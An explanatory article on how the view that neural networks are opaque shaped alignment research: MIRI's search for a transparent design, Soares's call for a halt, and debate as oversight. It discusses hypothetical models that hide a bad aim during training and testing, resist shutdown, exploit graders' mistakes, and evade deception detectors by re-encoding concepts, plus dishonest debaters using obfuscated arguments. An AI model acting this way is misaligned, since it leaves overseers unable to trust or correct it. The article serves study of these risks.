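# How the belief that neural networks are inscrutable shaped AI alignment research

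## What it means to call a neural network inscrutable

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers set by an automatic training procedure rather than by a programmer. The language models behind chatbots and AI agents are neural networks. Their developers can read all these numbers but mostly do not know what each one contributes, so people have long called neural networks opaque, inscrutable or "black boxes". The label has practical consequences in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Researchers who expect to understand networks may hope to find a dangerous aim inside a model before the model acts on it, while those who do not must rely on tests and restrictions or decide to build something else.

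### Weights, activations and training

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which is a small calculation. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple rule to the total. A common rule changes negative totals to zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the network computes new activations for every input. A language model's input is text converted to numbers, and its last layer gives a probability for each word that might come next. Large language models have billions or even trillions of parameters, which are their weights and constants, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025).

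Nobody knows in advance which values would work, so training starts from random ones. The usual procedure, gradient descent, needs a measure of error called the loss. For a language model the loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the word that in fact came next. For each weight the procedure calculates a slope, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and then moves the weight the other way:

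new weight = old weight − step size × slope

If the slope is 3 and the step size is 0.01, the weight drops by 0.03. Training a large model involves trillions of predictions and repeated adjustments like this one. Engineers choose the data, the network's layout and the update rule, but nobody decides that a certain weight should help with French verbs.

This is why people often say that neural networks are grown. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei credits the remark to Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, and compares developers to gardeners who choose the water, sunlight and trellis but not the plant's exact shape. Older AI programs were different. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM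 chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have explained every number in it, because they had put each one there for a purpose.

Papers disagree about where the opacity lies. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) locates it in the trained network and treats the training procedure as transparent, because students in a first machine-learning class often program it. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) finds opacity in training as well, since even designers with full access to the learning process may not understand how the network learns. Both can be right, because the update rule fits on one line even though the path a training run takes through billions of weights can't be described so briefly.

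### An example with every number in view

Suppose a network has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each either 0 or 1. Between the inputs and the output sit two "hidden" neurons, with these activations:

h₁ = max(0, 0.5a + 0.5b)

h₂ = max(0, 2a + 2b − 2)

output = 2h₁ − h₂

When both inputs are 1, the hidden activations are 1 and 2, and the output is 0. The arithmetic is easy to check by hand, but it doesn't show what the 2 means. Neither the weights nor the activations are labeled, so the only way to find out is to experiment. Trying the other inputs shows that the output is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, so the network detects whether its inputs differ. The second hidden neuron is active only when both inputs are on, and it cancels the first. Even this explanation leaves open what *a* and *b* represent, which might be light switches or votes.

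A language model has too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all, and its neurons need not have separate meanings. In a three-neuron example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, the first and second neurons active together might mean "cat", the first and third "chair", and the second and third "bread". Someone who examines only the first neuron will find that it is active for both cats and chairs, which have no obvious connection.

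In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Eamon Duede (2022) argues that neural networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense, because all their weights are open to inspection. In Duede's account, people still lack an interpretation of the mathematics that would let them understand how the parts work together to produce the output.

### Four claims in one word

"Inscrutable" can mean that a network's raw numbers are unreadable, that nobody understands networks yet, that nobody will understand them in time to matter, or that nobody could understand them even in principle. These claims justify quite different research.

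Hardly anyone disputes that a neural network's raw numbers are unreadable. Even *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 forum post that argues against describing networks as inscrutable, grants this at the outset. Unreadability alone is a reason to build better instruments and little else. The post imagines an astronomer in 1600 who despairs of Tycho Brahe's vast tables of observations, in which Kepler later found his laws, and advises colleagues to try some other method.

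The claim that nobody understands neural networks yet describes the current state of a science, so it can become outdated. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies recounts that researchers objected at once, including Neel Nanda, who leads work on understanding networks at Google DeepMind, and that a partner at the firm later conceded the statement was untrue. Understanding had advanced, though only in some areas. The same page describes how the research lab Transluce investigated a small language model that answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.9. Some of the strongest activations were associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, and in dates and verses 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered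 correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. If this temporary ignorance is the only problem, it is sensible to study the insides of networks and rely on other evidence until that research succeeds.

The claim about time adds a deadline. Yudkowsky is probably the person most associated with the phrase "giant inscrutable matrices", which appears in a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. The version of the list published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is about what people are "not on course to solve in practice in time", though readers often take it to mean that the problem can't be solved. Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. Amodei also describes a race between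 understanding and capability, but thinks it can be won. So the two disagree about a forecast, and there is little evidence to calibrate it. Yudkowsky and Soares guess on their website that the field has made between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the progress it needs. Anyone who accepts the deadline can try to speed up the science, slow AI development, or find safety methods that don't depend on the science. Amodei argues for speeding up the science, and wants export controls on chips partly to give it more time.

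The strongest claim is that understanding is impossible in principle, and the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the most exact version of it. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) quotes his definition: a process is essentially opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". Knowing "all" of them is a demanding standard, and an engineer could fall short of it yet still know everything that matters about one particular behaviour.

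*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes a more practical argument. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a paragraph. If such a short explanation captured what the model does, a far smaller model should have been able to do the same job. Danger also often lies in rare cases, which a summary may leave out. This is a good argument against a one-paragraph account of an entire model, but it has less force against an account of one behaviour, or against a body of knowledge that many people share, as biologists do. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) draws an optimistic comparison with biology, arguing that cells and genes once seemed irreducibly complex too and that networks should yield to a similarly enormous effort.

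No one has proved whether humans can fully understand neural networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a naive search for the smallest part of a network responsible for a behaviour is computationally intractable, but researchers get by with approximations, so the result limits one procedure and does not show that understanding is impossible. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that attempts to reverse-engineer networks rest on a belief that a human-understandable description exists, and that the field has no shared formal definition of such a description. If a complete human explanation is impossible, money spent on finding one is wasted, though coarser knowledge might still be possible. AI Frontiers recommends studying patterns across many neurons, much as meteorologists forecast the weather without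 following each molecule.

### Black-box and white-box methods

Safety methods also differ in the evidence they use. A black-box method uses only what goes into a model and what comes out. A white-box method uses the model's weights or activations. To see what this changes, compare the small network above with another one:

h₁ = max(0, 2a − 2b)

h₂ = max(0, 4b − 4a)

output = 0.5h₁ + 0.25h₂

| Inputs (a, b) | Hidden activations, first network | Hidden activations, second network | Output of both |
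|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 2, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5, 0 | 0, 4 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 0 |

These networks give the same output for every possible input, so no black-box test can tell them apart, but inspecting their activations distinguishes them immediately. The difference is harmless here, but with large models, testers can try only a sample of inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that two models may agree on that sample while one relies on a shortcut that fails on other inputs.

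White-box access also lets researchers intervene in a model, though this falls far short of understanding it. They can record activations while the model handles one prompt, insert them while it handles another, and see what changes. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have used this method to pinpoint where a model stores certain facts. But they have also found that editing a different part of the model sometimes alters the same knowledge, and that when they switch off one component, others may take over its function.

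Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it is a black-box method, even though it can feel like looking inside the model, because the reasoning is part of the model's output and may not match the computation that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues accordingly class work on monitoring models for deceptive intentions as behavioural. Tools that translate activations into English also produce text, but they are white-box methods because they start from the model's internals.

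Black-box evidence is enough for some purposes. Duede describes mathematicians who trained a network to predict one property of knots from several others. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, which persuaded them that a connection existed. The resulting conjecture still needed a mathematical proof, so nobody had to trust the network. But there is no such proof that an AI agent with access to a company's servers will behave well.

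### The black-box view and early attempts to look inside

Researchers have doubted for decades that the insides of neural networks could be understood. Amodei recalls a conventional wisdom that it was impossible. Some researchers accepted this opacity in exchange for better performance. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued, controversially, that opaque and complex learning systems were far more powerful than neat statistical formulas. Humphreys first developed the idea of essential opacity for computer simulations and later extended it to neural networks. In 2018 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, remarked that if simple rules could determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, somebody would have solved that problem ages ago.

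Meanwhile, other researchers, including Hinton, were looking inside networks and finding structure they could understand. Barez and colleagues begin their history in 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied which functions particular networks could represent. In 1986 Hinton showed that networks could learn concepts spread across many neurons, with individual neurons encoding recognisable features. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman tracked a small network's hidden activations as it processed a sentence word by word, and during the 1990s Lee Giles and colleagues extracted simple rule-following machines from trained networks. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found that the early layers of an image classifier detected edges and deeper layers detected more complex patterns. Olah's "Circuits" programme of 2020 treated whole networks as understandable features joined by understandable algorithms.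 These researchers worked in separate communities, and the earliest were not thinking about AI safety.

### Five responses

Alignment researchers have responded to opacity in five main ways. Some would replace opaque networks with systems designed to be understandable, or would not build powerful opaque systems at all. Others oversee what models do without examining their internals, by having AI systems argue against each other before a judge, testing models in staged situations, and limiting the damage that an untrustworthy model could cause. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A smaller group seeks formal explanations that a computer can check, so that an explanation too large for any person to read would still be useful. A growing body of work uses whatever partial readings of a model's internals are available to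 detect warning signs or adjust behaviour, without waiting for a complete explanation.

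## The view that opaque networks should be replaced or not built

The most drastic response to opacity is to give up on neural networks as the basis for powerful AI, either by inventing a more understandable kind of system or by building no powerful systems at all. Yudkowsky and Soares first favoured inventing an alternative, then favoured not building. MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and Soares later ran, made the same shift.

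### Why good behaviour in training gives little assurance

Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights according to its outputs. Developers may want a model that cares about telling the truth, but the loss can only measure whether its answers look truthful to the grader. Three models with different aims could give identical answers throughout training. One aims to tell the truth, and another aims to please the grader. The third has some unrelated aim and has worked out that truthful-looking answers will stop developers from changing it. All three would have the same loss, so the loss gives developers no reason to prefer the truthful model.

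In his 2022 list of dangers, which MIRI publishes, Yudkowsky supports this with human evolution, the only known case in which an outer process of optimisation produced general intelligence. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people did not come to want descendants above all else. They acquired desires that used to lead to descendants, and contraception lets them satisfy some of those desires without having children. Yudkowsky expects gradient descent to produce a similar mismatch. He also argues that training corrects a model's false beliefs, because they cause bad predictions, but may not correct a bad aim, because a model with a bad aim may still get the training examples right. He therefore expects a model's skills to carry over to new situations better than its good conduct does.

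The situations that matter most will be new to the model, because developers can't safely let it try to seize power in order to penalize it for doing so. They have to train it where it can do little harm and hope that it still behaves well where it could do a lot. A model that can tell these situations apart has a reason to behave well during training, whatever its goals. Testing has the same problem, because the model can choose outputs that mislead the testers.

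Developers who could read the three models' aims would keep the truthful one. The obstacle is the "giant inscrutable matrices," the many large grids of numbers that hold a network's weights. Yudkowsky complains that existing tools produce interesting graphs but can't answer "So was it planning how to kill us or not?" He also suspects that the thoughts behind the numbers are so alien that people would struggle to understand them even if they could see them clearly.

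The argument's weakest step is from "many aims would fit the training data" to "the model will probably have a bad one". Gradient descent starts from particular weights and moves in small steps, so it reaches some solutions much more easily than others, and an honest one might be among the easy ones. Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that gradient descent differs from natural selection, but he has only one example of general intelligence to generalise from. The more modest conclusion that we can't tell from good behaviour in training which aim produced it is much better supported.

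### Training against a detector

Suppose researchers do build a tool that gives a score for how deceptive a model's thoughts look. It would be tempting to add this score to the loss:

total loss = task loss + penalty × detector score

Yudkowsky wrote that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Training can lower a deception detector's score by making the model less deceptive, or by changing how the model represents deception so that the detector no longer picks it up.

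The two small networks above, which give the same output for every input, show how this could happen. In the first network, the second hidden neuron has an activation of 2 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, so an observer might reasonably label it "both inputs on". If developers penalised that activation, training could move to the second network, where the same neuron stays at 0 when both inputs are on. The penalty would disappear and the behaviour would not change, but the observer's label would be wrong.

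*The Story So Far*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a similar example in which developers don't want a model to think about cats. If they penalise activations that point in the "cat" direction during training, the model can store the concept elsewhere. Blocking that direction only after training prevents this, but the model may still reach the same result through related concepts that the detector missed.

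This argument has more force against training on a detector's readings than against using the detector as an alarm. Repeatedly discarding flagged models and training new ones would still favour models that escape detection, though less strongly. Yudkowsky separately objects to relying on alarms because discovering that one model is plotting doesn't tell anyone how to build a stronger model that isn't, and a company that stops at the warning may only leave the work to a less careful competitor.

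### MIRI's search for an understandable alternative

MIRI's first research agenda, from 2014, was about the theory of agents, and its early technical work had little to do with neural networks. The agenda focused on agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent is smaller than its environment, has to reason about itself, and may have parts that work against each other. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described the goal as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. Soares's example was infinity. He couldn't think coherently about it at ten, and neither could the best mathematicians of 1700, but he could by twenty because later mathematicians had worked out the concepts. MIRI hoped to do the same for ideas like "optimization" and "aiming" before anyone needed to aim a powerful AI system.

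Soares argued that an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broadly human-level or greater abilities) built on principles similar to those of current systems would be "too opaque to align in practice", even after major improvements in robustness. MIRI had therefore begun a second line of research in 2017, looking for new foundations for optimisation that would be transparent from the outset and would replace gradient descent. The researchers wanted a method as broadly applicable as gradient descent whose workings people could follow as a process of thought. They did not want to return to the hand-written rules of early AI. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematics, and reasoned about it with type theory, which keeps track of what kind of object each part of a program handles.

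Soares wrote that the new algorithms were not meant to compete with ordinary machine learning on speed or convenience, and would not soon be used for tasks like sorting cat pictures. But he also wrote that none of the researchers expected the programme to end soon.

MIRI's attempt to find foundations for AI without gradient descent lasted about two more years. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the institute would scale the work back and look for approaches more likely to succeed. One MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion in *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, still considered the earlier work on agents a clear success for its time. The employee also thought an ambitious research push in 2020 and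 2021 had been the right bet, though it "resulted in (essentially) nothing".

MIRI kept the technical details private by default, so outsiders can't judge how close it came or what went wrong. It was a small institute that tried for a few years, so its failure to find a replacement for the networks it distrusted is weak evidence that no transparent design exists. But the attempt was serious, and the researchers badly wanted to find one.

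### Soares's three obstacles and the call for a halt

By October 2023 Soares no longer thought that more research time would be enough. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he argues that early AI researchers at least tried to develop a theory of thinking, while most modern developers train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data. He thinks alignment requires a real science of artificial minds, and sees three obstacles to reaching one safely.

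Understanding how a network works makes AI both safer and more powerful. Soares predicts that a detailed look inside a language model will reveal "an incredible mess" of coincidences and hacks. Someone who untangles the mess to learn how to direct the system will also see where it is inefficient or interferes with itself. He guesses that the first big gains in capability will come before the first big gains in alignment, so alignment research will always be catching up. This is an odd position for an argument that began with the dangers of opacity, because it implies that understanding is dangerous too.

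The next obstacle is that officials wouldn't be able to recognise a real solution. Soares imagines a world that has halted AI progress and must decide who may proceed. Officials might cope if several teams had shown that they understood existing systems, for example by writing a program by hand to do something that only trained networks could do before, or by predicting strange failures in advance. He instead expects one company to report that its model rarely says bad words, another that its model failed a test of deception, and a third that AI systems will watch each other. Without a mature science, officials would have no good way to choose between these assurances, and they would find it hard to keep saying no to people with money and status.

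Finally, even a good theory has to work the first time it really matters. Soares compares this to testing a future dictator, Bob, by making him mock-dictator of a town. Bob's good conduct there shows little about what he would do with an army, because the townspeople can overpower him. A theory of how an AI system thinks might help researchers create a test that resembles a real opportunity to take power, but the test's reliability would depend on the theory's accuracy. A theory that has predicted well can still fail in new conditions. For example, Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for two centuries but would misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light.

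Soares concludes that people should "stop entirely" and look for another route to a good future, such as uploading human minds to computers. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* likewise says countries should coordinate to prevent powerful AGI for long enough to develop enhanced human intelligence or something similar, and that the resulting smarter people should then work on alignment. By then MIRI had made policy and public communication its main work. *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (2026) describes Yudkowsky and Soares as still expecting a rogue superintelligence unless someone makes a technical breakthrough. It puts almost everyone who works on or studies language models on the other side, though some of them worry a great deal about scheming AI.

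Critics have questioned the account of AI as a lost science. One reader of Soares's essay pointed to the Wright brothers, who came to doubt the published aerodynamic data, gathered better data by testing model wings in a wind tunnel, and used it to improve their gliders. On this view, people come to understand a machine by building and measuring it. In the discussion of *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, a defender of Soares replied that modern machine learning is closer to ancient cooking and medicine than to modern chemistry, because its practitioners have useful rules of thumb but can't predict or explain how a particular system works.

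Critics also point out that developers can train a language model to follow abstract principles written in plain English. They take this as evidence that models grasp human values and that training can direct them towards those values. Soares answers that convincing replies to moral questions mostly show that a model can predict what people would say or want to hear. This is a fair objection to citing a model's answers as proof of good aims, but it applies equally to citing them as proof of bad aims.

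### Reasons that have nothing to do with opacity

If someone invented a perfect tool for reading networks, researchers could tell the three models in the earlier example apart. That would be a large change, but much of Yudkowsky and Soares's case would remain.

Yudkowsky says that most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the first critical try. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas are sound. He also thinks time is short because the chips and algorithms are spreading, so weaker and weaker actors will be able to build dangerous systems. Human graders also make systematic mistakes, and a model that perfectly learns to earn their approval will learn to exploit those mistakes.

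Another reason concerns shutdown. An agent with almost any goal will do worse at it after someone turns it off, or as Yudkowsky puts it, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". MIRI tried and failed to write a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to get itself shut down. This was a failure in the theory of agents, where every part of the design was visible. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a shorter list meant to cover the basics that Yudkowsky's list omits, starts with the power of general intelligence. That reason also concerns what AI could do, not whether anyone can interpret it.

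So the belief in inscrutability explains MIRI's search for a transparent design quite directly. It explains the call for a halt only in part.

### Whether a readable design was ever available

Looking for a replacement made sense only if a more readable system could have the same abilities. The 2023 forum post *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that probably none could. Every intelligent animal thinks with a great many simple, connected units, and this arrangement evolved even in distantly related species. Engineers spent decades on specialised programs for vision, speech and translation, and then simple neural networks outperformed those programs within a few years. The author admits that this doesn't prove that intelligence needs such networks, but asks what those who disagree would predict instead.

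Other kinds of networks might be harder to understand. Biological neurons fire at different times, without a common clock, which makes their activity much harder to follow. If a machine stored its weights in physical artificial neurons, reading even one weight might be a massive undertaking. By comparison, an ordinary neural network is a digital file that anyone can copy, and it runs in an orderly sequence of steps. The post concludes that ordinary neural networks are by far the easiest to understand of the known ways to build general intelligence.

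The post also attributes most of the difficulty to the subject matter. A model that predicts text well must represent much of what people write about, including things that don't exist and things that couldn't exist. The author predicts "with high confidence" that any machine-learning model that predicts text as well as current ones will be very hard to interpret at first. This prediction remains untested because nobody has built a different kind of model that predicts text as well. The author adds that this could be very bad news, since the lack of an easier alternative doesn't make networks easier to interpret.

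In August 2025, forum writers returned to the question and asked whether inscrutability had been inevitable. They agreed that nobody would have typed in every fact, such as that tyres are usually black. Any capable system would have to learn such facts, and its learning rule might well be short and clear. But GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, already learned facts through a short, clear rule, so it remained unclear what a more transparent system would have looked like.

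One suggestion was a system with separate parts for forming beliefs, making plans and scoring outcomes, each with a known format. The idea was that people wouldn't need to read its billions of beliefs if they could read its goal. But a goal has to refer to something. If the goal is to "increase item 48,213", someone still has to find out what item 48,213 represents by reading the learned beliefs.

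Another participant defended MIRI's approach by analogy with computer security. Engineers who want secure software restrict how people write it, because it is very hard to prove anything about an arbitrary program afterwards. This is true even of some tiny programs. One takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Mathematicians have tried for decades to settle whether this always reaches 1. Restricting how programs are built could avoid such problems. This is a good reason to want a different method of building AI, but it doesn't show that one powerful enough exists.

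A related exchange compared two image classifiers, a neural network with 100 million weights and a Python program with 5 million lines of code and a million variables with nonsense names. The participant who proposed the comparison thought the program would be only slightly less inscrutable. The opponent replied that code has a discrete structure, so people can prove things about it more easily and can use software to simplify it. The first participant answered that proofs about code don't settle what a system will do in the real world, and that the simplified code would still be inscrutable, though less so than before. Whether proofs and explanations can be useful when no person can read them is a separate research question.

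The opponent also offered a small example that favours code. Researchers found that a network had learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, by using waves. The usual Python program for this is far easier to understand. But that program contains no unlabelled numbers, and nobody in the exchange could point to a program like it with the abilities of a language model. Both sides came to accept that a capable system's knowledge would be vast and mostly unlabelled. It is still unclear whether people could have kept the system's goals and planning separate and readable, and neither MIRI nor anyone else has demonstrated a way to do that at scale.

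### Yudkowsky's prediction for the end of 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares have mostly avoided dated forecasts about interpretability. The one clear exception is *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency*, a question Yudkowsky set up on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events and the price serves as an estimated probability. The question is whether anyone will find a useful pattern inside a large language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science researchers in 2006. Yudkowsky judges the answer himself, and sold his shares to avoid a conflict of interest.

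To count, the discovery has to teach people something new about how a mind can represent meaning. In a well-known experiment, researchers found where a model stored the Eiffel Tower's location and edited that information so that the model placed the tower in Rome. Yudkowsky gave this as an example of what would not count, because programmers could already represent a fact like that decades ago. Map coordinates inside a model wouldn't count either, nor would a statistical method that people knew in 2006. When a trader asked for an example of a behaviour whose explanation might qualify, Yudkowsky suggested "Being able to talk like a person."

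Traders and Yudkowsky have discussed these limits in the comments. One trader proposed a study of how models track which attribute belongs to which person, for instance that Alice lives in Paris. Another objected that early AI programs already did this, with expressions such as "lives(Alice, Paris)". Yudkowsky said that a new or more compact way to represent interventions (deliberate changes to a cause) would definitely count, but that extracting knowledge in a familiar format would not if the way the model learned it remained a mystery.

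Traders gave Yudkowsky's question a 26 per cent chance of a yes when 789 people had taken part, 20 per cent at 799 and 11 per cent at 802. A "no" can't become final before the year ends, but the odds were moving towards it.

If the market resolves to "no", that would support Yudkowsky's forecast that people would not gain "any inkling" of the thinking that lets language models do much more than the AI of 2006. It would be weaker evidence that networks are unreadable. One trader wondered whether everything in a model might turn out to consist of a dozen familiar components arranged in familiar ways. Researchers who discovered this would understand the model very well, but the market could still resolve to "no".

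## Debate: judging answers without looking inside the model

Researchers who can't replace opaque networks can still try to grade their answers more accurately. Models learn to exploit a grader's mistakes, and graders will make more mistakes as models take on work that people can't check. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. One proposed solution is debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge and training rewards the winner.

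Debate appeals to people who expect networks to stay opaque because its safety argument rests on incentives. A debater that lies gives its opponent a way to win, so lying should be a losing strategy if the opponent is good at exposing lies. The judge reads only the transcript and never needs to know what any weight or activation means. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives opacity as a motive, saying that the speed and complexity of AI computations make exhaustive inspection impossible, so developers need another way to supervise "powerful, yet opaque" systems. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about debate research at Anthropic, describes the hope that whenever people rely on an answer, a person will have fully understood why it is correct, which would not require understanding the model.

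Debate does not address part of Yudkowsky's worry. It is meant to ensure that a model must tell the truth to please the grader, but a model with a hidden aim could debate honestly until it had a chance to act on that aim.

### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method while working at OpenAI. The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
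2. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most useful true things.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and training adjusts both to win more often.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on vacation. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali", which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue this one line of argument until neither expects another statement to change the judge's mind. Strong debaters will already have picked the points that matter most, so they don't list every fact about Alaska and Bali. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice who can't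 evaluate expert moves can still count the score at the end.

The same network can play both sides, which keeps them equally strong. Developers can also train another model to imitate the human judge, because people don't have time to judge every debate. After training, users can skip the debate and ask for the answer.

### Finding one false figure among 1,024

Debate works best when the debaters can narrow a dispute about something large to a dispute about something small. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers, but the same approach works for a list of payments.

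Suppose a company made 1,024 payments, and the judge wants the total but has no time to add them up. Alice says $51,300. Bob says $51,200, which is correct. Alice must commit to a subtotal for each half of the list, and the two must add up to $51,300. Because that total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too. Alice says $25,900 for the first 512 payments and $25,400 for the rest. Bob challenges the $25,400, and Alice has to split it the same way.

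| Halvings | Payments in dispute | Alice's total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–1,024 | $51,300 | $51,200 |
| 1 | 513–1,024 | $25,400 | $25,300 |
| 2 | 513–768 | $13,000 | $12,900 |
| 3 | 641–768 | $6,450 | $6,350 |
| 4 | 641–704 | $3,340 | $3,240 |
| 5 | 673–704 | $1,710 | $1,610 |
| 6 | 689–704 | $890 | $790 |
| 7 | 697–704 | $505 | $405 |
| 8 | 697–700 | $310 | $210 |
| 9 | 699–700 | $198 | $98 |
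| 10 | 700 | $147 | $47 |

The judge looks up payment 700, sees $47 and declares Bob the winner. The judge had to do ten simple additions to check that Alice's subtotals matched, and look up one payment. Bob would still have found a false subtotal at every step if Alice had spread the extra $100 over many payments. If Alice had told the truth, he would have found none. Doubling the list adds one more halving, so twenty halvings are enough for a million payments.

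### What the theory proves and what it assumes

Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, the program can answer only the questions it can solve within that time. With one adviser, it can also answer questions whose solutions it can check. With two debaters, the answer depends on whether Alice can make an opening statement and then respond to whatever Bob says, at every turn, so that the judge finally says yes.

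If the number of turns can grow polynomially too, perfect play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it would need exponentially many steps. These include playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical process that involves no chance for an exponential number of steps. So in theory a weak judge can supervise debaters that are exponentially more capable.

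The theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether people are good enough judges. They also worry that, during training, both debaters might learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. The first debater to start lying again could then win.

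*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) weakened the assumption about computing power. In its protocols, the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many. However, debaters have to write out a complete argument, which gives up much of the advantage of focusing on one disputed point. For a computer program, this would mean documentation thorough enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

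### False arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the payments example, Bob always knew which subtotal was wrong. Real debaters may know that a conclusion is false but not where the argument for it fails.

Experiments with people revealed this problem. Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that he had hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to run debates about physics problems, with a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes found several winning tricks and changed the rules to stop them, but there was one she couldn't stop. A dishonest debater could present a long, complicated argument that sounded right but had a flaw neither debater could find. When the honest debater said there must be a mistake, the dishonest one could ask where it was.

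Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a false argument has 100 steps, one of them is wrong, and neither side knows which. If Bob challenges a step at random, he has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting the flaw, so the judge will usually see a plausible argument survive its only challenge. Irving thinks that any scalable oversight method could run into this problem once models are beyond reliable human supervision. Reading Alice's activations wouldn't locate the flaw either, since Alice doesn't know where it is. At best it might show that Alice believes the conclusion is false. Researchers who work on eliciting latent knowledge (what a model knows but may not report) hope to uncover beliefs like this.

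Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply with new rules that don't require Bob to find the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, Alice breaks a claim into smaller claims and Bob gives a probability for each. Alice then has to pick one that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If Alice has hidden a flaw so well that even she can't find it, she can't show that Bob's doubts are unreasonable, and Bob wins. They prove that an honest Bob can win this way, on average, with about as much computation as Alice uses.

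But Bob can also defeat some true arguments by doubting many of their steps a little. If an argument needs 100 independent steps and each is 99.9 per cent likely to be right, the conclusion is about 90 per cent likely. If Bob's doubts lower each step to 99 per cent, the conclusion falls to about 37 per cent. An honest Alice is therefore guaranteed to win only with a "stable" argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small changes. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, so it loses useful answers but doesn't accept false ones. In code review, Alice might make her argument stable by supplying enough tests that no single one is decisive.

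The original main theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which three of the authors found and fixed. The corrected theorem is a real advance, but it doesn't establish how many important questions have stable arguments. Irving, one of its authors, still said in the 2026 interview, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

### Experiments up to 2024

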